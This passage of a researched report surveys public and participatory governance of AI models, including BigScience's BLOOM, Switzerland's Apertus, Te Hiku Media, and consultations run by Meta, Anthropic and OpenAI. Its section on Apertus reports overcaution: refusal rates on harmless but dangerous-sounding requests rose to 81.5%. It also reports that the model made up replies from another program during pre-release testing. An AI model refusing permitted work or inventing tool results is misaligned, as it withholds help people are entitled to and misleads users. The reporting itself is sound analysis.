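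In San Francisco, the same man would have access to a state channel for reporting AI incidents, but SB 53 reserves it for events such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, so a bad ranking in an emergency department wouldn't qualify. He would have to use ordinary malpractice and product liability law, and would probably start with the hospital because it is easier to identify than whoever trained the model in its software.

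## Models built by public and multi-stakeholder bodies

The patients in Lyon and San Francisco could complain or sue after a model harmed them, but neither had any part in making it. A few projects have tried to give more people a say in how models are made, or at least to take those decisions away from companies. An international group of volunteers built BLOOM, Swiss public institutions run Apertus, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, makes speech software from recordings that Māori speakers gave it.

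### A thousand volunteers and a French supercomputer

BLOOM began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience* that companies were then training most of the largest language models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be harmed by them. The founders won a grant of computing time on Jean Zay and opened their project, BigScience, to anyone who wanted to join. More than 1,200 people registered. The organisers could trace direct contributions to 365 of them, who lived in at least 38 countries.

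The volunteers worked in thirty groups, up from an initial ten, on subjects such as model design, data and law. Anyone could join several groups or start a new one. Groups decided by consensus, so they had to deal with the concerns of members who were directly affected or had relevant expertise before going ahead.

Members wrote an ethical charter through calls and written comments. Few took part until they had a first draft to debate. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire. This reached people who had no time for long discussions about ethics, but gave them less opportunity to dispute individual points.

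The charter committed BigScience to inclusivity and to working in many languages, and the data groups put this into practice. They started with eight widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers to help choose sources. Any three members fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide how engineers processed the text. This rule gave volunteers real power, since they could add a language without persuading a company that it had a market. The finished collection contained 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

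The volunteers had limited time to deliberate because the data had to be ready when their time on the Jean Zay supercomputer began. They therefore worked out rules for handling data while they were already collecting it. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem by committing its own resources, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much otherwise. The members also did not represent everyone whom language models affect. Only 24 people answered a closing survey; most had a background in computer science, and some criticised the dominance of English.

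Active members of BigScience were on the third step of the scale of influence because an unresolved objection could hold up a decision. People who never joined were on the first step. They could read most of the working documents but could not block a decision.

### From charter to licence

A charter has no legal force by itself, so BigScience also wrote a licence. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes how the licence turned the charter's value of openness into a right for anyone to use, change and share BLOOM, and its value of responsibility into a list of thirteen forbidden uses. The drafters drew on the model card's description of BLOOM's abilities and likely failures to choose these uses. Thirty legal scholars also spent a week studying how the law in different countries would treat such a model. Anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it,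 must impose at least the same restrictions.

The uses BLOOM's terms forbid include giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing machine-written text without saying so. The ban on medical advice would probably stop the hospital from building its triage assistant on BLOOM. That might well protect the man in the emergency department, but he would have had no more say in the ban than if Meta's lawyers had written it.

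Licences of this type, known as Responsible AI Licences or RAILs, spread to other models. BigCode, a successor to BigScience, used one for its code-writing model StarCoder and required anyone who shared a modified version to supply a model card at least as good as the original one. But nearly all the StarCoder applications that Jewitt and colleagues checked had dropped that type of licence. Its drafters had thought carefully about ethics and consulted widely, but their terms were no easier to enforce than a company's.

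BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022 and released BLOOM that July. According to the project's technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience aimed to publicly release a large language model, and most of the organised work ended once it had done so. Some members moved on to BigCode or to BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums.

BigScience never became a legal entity, so employees of technology companies could join without asking their managers to approve a formal partnership. But it also couldn't pay contributors or hire staff to continue the work after the volunteers left. BLOOM's weights are still available, but the community that wrote its rules no longer meets to change them.

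### Swiss money and Swiss values

Three permanent institutions lead Apertus: the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which supplies computing time through a grant. Federal money pays for most of their work, so Swiss voters have some indirect control over the project through the parliament that sets the budget, as they do over other university research.

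Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Apertus*. They trained it in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies' crawlers not to collect them, and applied those requests to copies that others had collected years earlier.

Apertus 1.5, which can also handle images and sound, followed in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project publishes its weights, data, code, training recipes and values. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose much less. If Apertus gives the student in Nairobi a strange answer about Taiwan, her university can look up the training examples and the instructions that the engineers used to judge answers.

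The Swiss AI Charter sets out the model's values in eleven articles, on matters such as accuracy, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The team based it on Swiss constitutional traditions, including neutrality, federalism and decision by consensus. Parts of it are politically contestable. Under one clause, the model should encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts", and someone who thinks their country needs radical change could reasonably object.

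The team wrote the charter without a vote by residents, then surveyed 163 people in Switzerland through an online panel and a university laboratory. Participants read the articles one at a time and rated whether chatbots should follow each one, on a scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The team reported average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. With those included, about 91% of answers were favourable.

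High agreement is unsurprising when the questions include whether a chatbot should be accurate and polite. Each article combines three to nine clauses, so a respondent who liked neutrality but disliked gradualism had to give a single answer for both. The survey's main question did not let respondents propose new articles or remove existing ones. Their ranking of the articles was perhaps more informative, and they placed collective decision-making among the least important.

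This was weak consultation, since residents gave opinions on a finished draft and the team reported no change as a result. Hernández-Cano and colleagues said they planned to open the charter to other institutions and communities through a "democratized process". No such process appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

### A Chinese model as judge

For the first version of Apertus, engineers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to apply the charter in training. They separated controversial subjects from ordinary ones. On the controversial subjects, they gave Qwen3-32B the full text of the charter and had it rate candidate answers from 1 to 9, then compare the best five in pairs. Training then made Apertus more likely to give the highly rated answers.

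For version 1.5, the engineers gave a newer Qwen model the charter and each of Apertus's answers, and used it to generate written feedback on how to follow the charter more closely. They added that feedback to the original question and measured how it changed the probability Apertus gave to each word of its answer. They then trained Apertus to match the new probabilities when the feedback was absent. The stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours.

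Only the smaller model got this training. The larger one became worse at mathematics in early tests, so the engineers released it without the charter stage. They later found that a mismatch in their settings had caused the problem. They had also tried having the smaller model criticise its own answers, which brought it closer to the charter than Qwen's feedback did but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so they used Qwen. Both times the engineers decided how much of the charter to give up for better mathematics, and nobody had asked the surveyed residents about that trade-off.

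Relying on Qwen could also introduce some of Alibaba's judgements into Apertus. The charter calls for neutrality, but what a Qwen model rates as neutral on Taiwan may depend on how Alibaba trained it. It is unknown whether this happened, but outsiders can investigate because the team published the judge's instructions.

Post-training made Apertus 1.5 very cautious. On a set of requests that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues note that some of these requests deserve a refusal, and that most of the increase came from general training on preferred answers, before the charter stage. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose might still get no more help from Apertus than from Llama.

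### Clicking to agree, and testing before release

Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus 1.5 from Hugging Face. The site records their agreement, and the Apertus team can use the same system to send them updates. This gives the policy a stronger legal basis than Alibaba's policy, which the Qwen licence doesn't mention. But Apertus is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets people redistribute the model without the policy.

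A month before the release, fifteen organisations with about fifty engineers and experts tested the model. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger version sometimes asked another program for information and then made up the reply, and the team corrected the fault. Outside safety testers also received copies with the refusals removed, since anyone could remove them after release. Under the team's policy, a single danger that is both likely and severe can stop a release. This consultation was more useful than the survey because the testers saw the model while the team could still change it, although the team kept the final decision.

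### Recordings that stay with their communities

Te Hiku Media belongs collectively to several iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud for a speech-recognition project, and about 2,500 contributed more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. Large companies had little reason to build such software because, as Mozilla notes, the Māori language has hardly any commercial market. An American company nevertheless offered to pay for Māori speech data, and Te Hiku turned it down.

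Te Hiku based its own licence on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship. It sees itself as the recordings' guardian, with a duty to the people who gave them and to their descendants. Anyone else using the data must ask permission, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass benefits back to Māori. Under an open licence, a foreign company could have trained a product on the recordings and sold it back to the people who made them.

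The iwi are on the fourth step of the scale for decisions about the recordings because they control those decisions through an organisation they own. An individual speaker has less power. Someone from another part of the country who contributed a few phrases, for example, depends on Te Hiku's trustees to act as good guardians.

The licence works partly because Te Hiku keeps the files. If Te Hiku published them for anyone to download, it would struggle, as Meta does, to find out who was breaking its terms.

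### Who controls an open project

The 2025 study by Linåker, Ding and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, gives a broader view of how such projects run. The researchers interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They found five forms of organisation:

- a single company;
- a single research institute;
- several research institutes together;
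- a grassroots group with a non-profit sponsor;
- a grassroots group with a company as sponsor.

These forms differ in how far they centralise control and how they involve outsiders. BigScience fits the last form and Apertus the third. Outsiders contributed to datasets, tests and software tools as well as to models. But the researchers note that most open models still follow a "develop-then-release" approach, in which outsiders can do little until the weights are public. The study was exploratory and covered only developers, so it can't show how common each form is or whether users felt they had any influence.

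*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies a stricter test, under which a resource is a commons only if a defined community sets the rules for its use, so publishing a model's weights isn't enough. The paper builds on political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how fishers, farmers and herders manage shared resources without selling them off or handing them to the state. Ostrom found eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share, and the paper applies them to five resources that AI depends on: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy.

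Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM as strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. That rating fairly describes how BigScience worked while building the model, but it fits less well after the model's release.

| Ostrom's principle | While BigScience was building BLOOM | Since the release |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Registered members in defined groups | Anyone can download the model |
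| Benefits match contributions | Volunteers gave time and gained skills, contacts and publications | Companies can use it and give nothing back |
| People affected can change the rules | Members could, by consensus | No active body to change them |
| Monitoring | Open working documents and a published carbon footprint | No known monitoring of use |
| Graduated penalties | A code of conduct | Legal action under the licence, with no known case |
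| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Discussion within and between groups | None known |
| Freedom to organise | No known interference, but no legal entity either | The same |
| Several layers of organisation | Thirty groups and project-wide meetings | None active |

The third row matters most for people affected by the rules. Ostrom's principle covers most of them, but BigScience applied it only to those who had joined. Garrido-Merchán also argues that projects last longer when they share several resources at once, and gives this kind of collaboration as an example. BLOOM combined public computing, open weights and shared documentation, yet the organisation behind it lasted about a year and a half. Its lack of staff and a legal entity probably mattered more than the number of resources it shared.

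### Public, open and participatory

People often praise projects like these as "public" or "open" as though either word meant that the public had a say.

| Project | Owner or sponsor | What others can get | Who had influence, and on which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Volunteers, with a company's staff and a public supercomputer | Weights and code, with thirteen forbidden uses | Active members: third. Everyone else: first |
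| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Weights, data, code, recipes and charter | Surveyed residents and outside testers: second. Everyone else: first |
| Te Hiku Media's recordings | Several iwi | Access by permission only | The iwi, through their broadcaster: fourth |
| DeepSeek V4, for comparison | A private company | Weights under the MIT licence | Everyone outside: first |

Apertus is the most public and the most open of the four, but it gave outsiders less influence than BLOOM or Te Hiku. Te Hiku's recordings are the least open, and the communities' power comes from those restrictions. Public computing centres, like Apertus, are public but limit outside influence. Garrido-Merchán points out that the American and European schemes for sharing publicly funded computers let administrators decide who may use them and give users no formal role in the decision.

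Openness doesn't guarantee that people benefit. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) distinguish a licence that lets anyone use a model from the computers, data and skills needed to use it. At the time of the report, an international alliance that certifies software and other resources as "digital public goods" had not yet recognised any AI system.

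### What independence costs

These projects spend far less than the largest companies. BLOOM's computing grant was worth an estimated €3 million. The Apertus team's allocation of 9 million chip-hours for version 1.5 would cost about $27 million at $3 an hour. In 2019, Te Hiku won NZ$13 million over seven years from the New Zealand government. Meta, by contrast, is investing more than $100 billion in AI.

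Developers with less money can do less training. According to the formula for the EU's threshold, training the larger Apertus 1.0 model took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of what Meta had used a year earlier for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The Apertus team also shares its supercomputer with other scientists. For about two weeks during the work on version 1.5, another project needed the whole machine, so the engineers could train only at night and at weekends. The two versions of Apertus came out thirteen months apart, compared with six months for Meta's Muse Spark and Muse Wonder.

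The Apertus 1.5 models had uneven test results. The smaller model followed instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including several from companies. The larger one scored 70.1% on a test of using other software, just behind the 71.6% of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. On a test of finding and combining information in very long texts, it scored 65.9%, while a Qwen model less than half its size scored 94.9%. The larger Apertus model also gave false answers to 59.6% of questions on a test of short factual answers.

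A hospital would worry more about that last figure than about any clause in the charter. With Apertus, hospital staff could check what the model had learned and which values its engineers had aimed for, and they could run a compressed version of the larger model on a single high-end chip. But a triage assistant that invents facts is dangerous however openly it was developed, and the hospital might reasonably choose a better model from a company that discloses much less.

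## Experiments in asking the public

The Apertus team surveyed 163 people about a charter it had already written. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked much larger groups how AI should behave. Meta invited people to spend a weekend discussing chatbots, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed, and OpenAI compared people's preferences with its own rulebook.

### A weekend discussing chatbots

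Meta has run Community Forums since 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Each one is a mini-public, a group chosen to mirror a population, which discusses an issue and gives a judgement. Participants answer a survey, study briefing materials that outside advisers have checked, and talk by video in groups of eight to ten. Software manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk and steps in if someone is rude. Participants also question a panel of experts, then answer the survey again.

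In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta announced its first forum on generative AI. It acknowledged that companies put "values" into their models and said those values should reflect viewpoints from throughout society.

The forum took place that October in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels, about a third of whom were interested in taking part. The researchers invited 3,974 of them and set others aside as a control group, which answered the surveys but joined no discussions. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part.

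Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and they weighted the results to match each country by age, gender and education. This weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, almost certainly well above the national share in 2023. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious, so the forum probably made the public look a little more permissive than it was.

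Participants considered 38 proposals. The table gives the share who supported some of them after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| They should use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
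| Chatbots should be as human-like as possible if the user is informed | 63% | 58% | 62% | 52% |
| Informed users should be able to get answers that some people might find offensive | 50% | 42% | 51% | 51% |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |

Support for letting chatbots remember conversations more than doubled in every country when the proposal included notifying users and letting them delete the record, a result an engineer could act on. The result on offensive answers is much less useful, because either decision would disappoint about half of a company's users.

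The discussions changed fewer opinions than Meta's publicity suggests. American participants' ratings moved significantly more than the control group's on only four proposals, and chance alone would produce about two such results in about 36 comparisons. Spanish participants changed their views on eleven. In the US, an ordinary survey might therefore have given Meta nearly the same answers for less money. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion people keep after hearing the arguments against it deserves more weight than a first reaction. That seems fair, although the percentages alone don't distinguish between the two.

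### What Meta changed, and what it didn't

Writing for Meta, Broxmeyer (2024) presented the results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* as feedback to complement expert advice, and said they could "help plan for future work". Two years later, in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta made a stronger claim, crediting the forum with guiding its notices about AI features and its approach to what chatbots may remember. Meta also said the results helped a design team choose a more neutral default personality for its AI agents.

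These changes match what participants asked for, but it's hard to know how many Meta would have made anyway. Other companies were giving users similar controls over memory at about the same time, and Meta doesn't name any plan it dropped because participants disliked it.

Meta's account also leaves out the result on romance, although at least 73% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The forum's proposal on romance didn't ask about children specifically, but most participants opposed romantic chatbots for anyone.

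Meta says a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality contributed directly to the addition of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. The company has been vaguer about the effects of its later forums on AI.

| Date | Participants | Main questions | Change that Meta attributes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide chatbots? | Notices, controls over memory, a more neutral default |
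| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and proactive should AI agents be? | None specific |
| November 2025 | 550 in India and the United States | What privacy should people expect around AI glasses, and who should set the rules? | None known |
| November 2025, with five other companies | 503 in India and the United States | How should people use AI agents? | None specific |

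The 2024 forum used the method in countries that companies consult less often. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember them, if users have control, and preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. They deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, according to Stanford University's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. The discussion of cultural adaptation therefore excluded Nigerians who speak only Hausa and Indians who speak only Tamil.

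After that forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Stanford also planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain what Meta had done with their views. So far Meta has reported back in some detail on the 2023 forum, but on the 2024 forum it says only that the findings offer "a helpful perspective".

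### Six companies and one agenda

In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in sponsoring a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip. Civil society groups and academics from the United States and India checked the briefing materials, and some of them answered participants' questions. The 503 participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk jobs but wary of using agents for medical or financial jobs. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants became more open to the riskier jobs if a person had to approve the final step.

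This last finding suggests that people would accept the triage assistant more readily if a nurse could overrule it. But the participants were discussing agents that work for them, whereas the man in the emergency department isn't the software's user and can't approve the final step.

A forum with several sponsors has one clear advantage over Meta's own, because a single company finds it harder to choose questions that favor its plans. But with several sponsors, it is also less clear who should respond. Meta's page on the forum, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, calls public consultation an important step but does not commit Meta to any specific action. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for 2026, though in August the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab still listed only the 2025 one.

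### What Meta has not asked about

None of the 38 proposals in 2023 concerned licences, safety thresholds or the release of weights, and neither did the published questions for the later forums. Between October 2023 and October 2026 Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, stopped and then resumed publishing weights, and replaced its safety framework, apparently without consulting a forum on any of these decisions.

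Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it matters to society, involves difficult trade-offs and affects a whole area of policy, not just one product. Releasing weights seems to meet all three criteria. Meta may worry that the subject is too technical, and the 2023 results give some support to that concern. After a weekend of learning, only 37% of the American participants picked the correct description of how a chatbot works, up from 30% beforehand. No more than half of the participants in any country got it right.

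The public's lack of technical knowledge isn't a very good reason to leave the subject out of a forum. People can say how much risk of a cyberattack they would accept in return for free software without knowing how a neural network works, much as jurors can weigh a chemist's evidence without being chemists. A forum could reasonably advise on how much hacking ability is too much, though it would be a poor way to measure how well a model can hack.

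With its forum on AI glasses, Meta has come closest to asking who should govern AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked the 319 American participants who should decide how people may use the glasses in public.

| Who should decide about use in public | Support after discussion | Opposition after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves, guided by social norms | 67.9% | 17.9% |
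| Governments | 38.9% | 46.4% |
| Companies | 23.9% | 63.2% |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 19.6% | 65.5% |
| Nobody, because there should be no rules | 24.3% | 64.5% |

Participants in a forum that Meta organised opposed letting companies decide by more than two to one, and their favourite answer was individual choice. Stanford didn't offer public panels as an option, so the result doesn't show whether participants wanted them. For offices and schools, 80.4% favoured rules made by the workplace or school itself. Participants seem to have trusted whoever was closest to the situation. They might likewise want a hospital to decide how its triage assistant works, but individual choice would not help a patient who has no chance to choose.

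### About 1,000 Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went further by letting members of the public propose the rules. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a written list of principles, called a constitution, which a model uses during post-training to choose between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a new model trained on a list from the public instead of Anthropic's.

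A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, without talking to one another. Taiwan's government had earlier used it to inform its rules for ride-hailing apps. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing principles. Each participant voted on at least 30 statements before adding any. In total, participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

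The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They counted a statement as irrelevant if Anthropic couldn't carry it out by changing the constitution, so they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. For the same reason, they would have rejected a rule about how Anthropic releases its models.

### Scoring agreement across groups

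A simple count of votes would let a large group outvote a small one every time. Polis therefore sorts voters into groups before it scores the statements. The software places people who voted alike near each other on a map, then divides the map into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the next step. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

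(number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together.

Suppose there are two groups, one of 100 people and one of 20, and everyone votes. A rule that 99 people in the large group and 2 in the small one support has 84% of all votes, but its score is low:

(100 / 102) × (3 / 22) ≈ 0.13

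A second rule has the support of 75 people in the large group and 15 in the small one. It has only 75% of all votes, but it scores about four times as much:

(76 / 102) × (16 / 22) ≈ 0.54

The second rule would still have failed in Anthropic's experiment. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and the last statement included scored 0.723. Polis had found two groups of participants, so a statement that both groups supported equally needed about 85% support in each to reach that score. Huang and colleagues chose 95 to keep the two constitutions comparable and to avoid training problems, and they acknowledge that there was no correct place to stop.

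The score depends heavily on how the software groups participants. With the same votes, a rule that has 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.41 if there are four.

It also protects a minority only if the minority forms its own group. Polis put 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. Suppose that 50 people in the larger group are disabled and all oppose a rule that would make a chatbot harder for them to use, while everyone else supports it. The rule scores (659 / 710) × (387 / 388), or about 0.93, and passes easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which is about right for these 50 people but too strong for a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group.

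### How the public's model behaved

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else identical, so any difference between the two had to come from the principles.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's principles more often described behaviour to avoid.

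The public's model and the standard one scored about the same on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who compared their answers found them equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report that the standard model had a small, only just statistically significant advantage on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test for social bias, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more likely to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the standard model refused to answer. On ordinary political questions, it more often declined to give an opinion. Both tendencies fit a constitution that stresses objectivity, but the researchers wrote some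 of their prompts to bring out differences, so the examples may exaggerate them.

Nobody measured directly whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such a model follows any specific principle. The constitution also gave no guidance for conflicts between principles. If a nurse asks about a lethal dose, a model that prioritizes helpfulness might answer, while one that prioritizes safety might refuse. Because the public had voted on such aims separately, the training process in effect determined which took priority.

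The public had supplied enough material for a complete constitution, but Anthropic kept the public's model as a research project and chose which part of the material to use in its commercial models. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI tests its rulebook against the public

In 2025, OpenAI researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether they agreed with the company's existing rulebook, the Model Spec. Around a third of the participants were in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could write their comments in their own language (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

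OpenAI showed participants requests on subjects where people's values differ, each with four possible answers, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. Participants did this without reading the Model Spec. Three of the answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Each person judged between five and twenty requests.

The researchers then gave the Model Spec to another of their models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to it. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

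The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI probably compared the answers two at a time, in which case random rankings would have agreed with participants' rankings half the time. OpenAI also notes that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model's rankings may have matched participants' partly because of that training, regardless of what the Model Spec says.

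OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects to need automation for larger consultations, because a researcher can't read the comments of a million people.

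OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It accepted some changes for its next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It held back mainly in two areas, apparently erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution, because participants had judged one conversation at a time. Someone who sees no harm in a single persuasive political message might still object to a machine that sends millions of them.

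The same argument shows how little the participants had been able to consider. OpenAI could have told them about the risk of mass persuasion and asked again, as a Community Forum would have done, but it weighed that risk internally. It also didn't check whether people agreed with the final wording. OpenAI had said from the start that changes to the rules at the top of the Model Spec, which take priority over all the others, were less likely to succeed, so the public had the most influence over the lower-priority rules.

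OpenAI has since named collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not widely known to have done anything comparable, although either might have consulted users in China without attracting attention abroad. OpenAI's participants included people in Kenya, so the student in Nairobi could have told OpenAI what she thought of its chatbot's answers, but she has had no known opportunity to tell DeepSeek what R1 should say about Taiwan.

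### Who is missing from a sample of 1,000

These trials show that a company can consult the public about a model's behaviour. Ordinary people took part in large numbers, gave usable answers and, in Anthropic's case, wrote rules that did not visibly harm the model's abilities. Any company with the money to train a leading model can also afford to recruit 1,000 people.

It's harder to say whom the participants represented. Anthropic excluded people unfamiliar with AI, OpenAI excluded people who can't read English, and YouGov's panels consist of people who have chosen to answer surveys. Each choice made the research easier but left out people whom a model might affect even if they never use it, such as patients who have never heard of generative AI but are ranked by a triage assistant.

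Better recruitment would fix only part of this. A perfect random sample of 1,000 people would include about two with a condition that affects one person in 500. A general sample suits questions that concern nearly everyone, such as whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine. For a rule on lethal doses, a developer would learn more by also seeking out emergency nurses, people who have survived an overdose and the families of people who died from one. Te Hiku could ask Māori speakers about Māori recordings because it knew whose interests were at stake, but Meta doesn't know where people will use a model that anyone can download.

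### How far the answers travel

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to do with them. This is consultation, the second step on the scale. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly independent of the labs.

Even when a company accepts the public's advice, the resulting changes may not reach people who use open weights. Most of the changes Meta credits to its 2023 forum apply to its own apps. A notice that a chatbot remembers past conversations, or a button that deletes them, is part of the software around a model, so someone who downloads Llama gets neither and has to build their own.

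Anthropic's method would suit an open-weight model better, because training puts the public's rules into the weights, but Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. OpenAI publishes the weights of some models, including gpt-oss, which it released about three weeks before it announced the results of its consultation. The revised Model Spec could not change the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

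## Arguments over who should decide, and the designs proposed

The people whom Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI consulted could not stop a release, and apparently nobody asked them whether a model's weights should be public. Political philosophers have long argued about whether people who are consulted but have no power to decide are owed more of a say. The question is harder to avoid with open weights because the developer can't recall them after release.

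### What being affected entitles people to

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl set out the principle of affected interests, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that publishes a model that is good at hacking. If a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, the patients are harmed because of a risk that the company's executives accepted for them.

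The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them would give them a say in choices that belong to someone else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but she has the right to decide without putting it to a vote among the five of them. A developer could say the same about weights it paid hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The best reply is that a rejected suitor loses something he had no right to, whereas hospital patients do have a right not to be put in serious danger, so owning explosives does not settle whether someone may store them next to a hospital.

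This reply supports a narrower claim than Dahl's. It gives outsiders a strong case for a say in safety tests and the release of weights, but a weak one for a say in whether a chatbot sounds cheerful. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it burdens third parties, when those people can't reasonably avoid the burden, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble of sharing it. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release.

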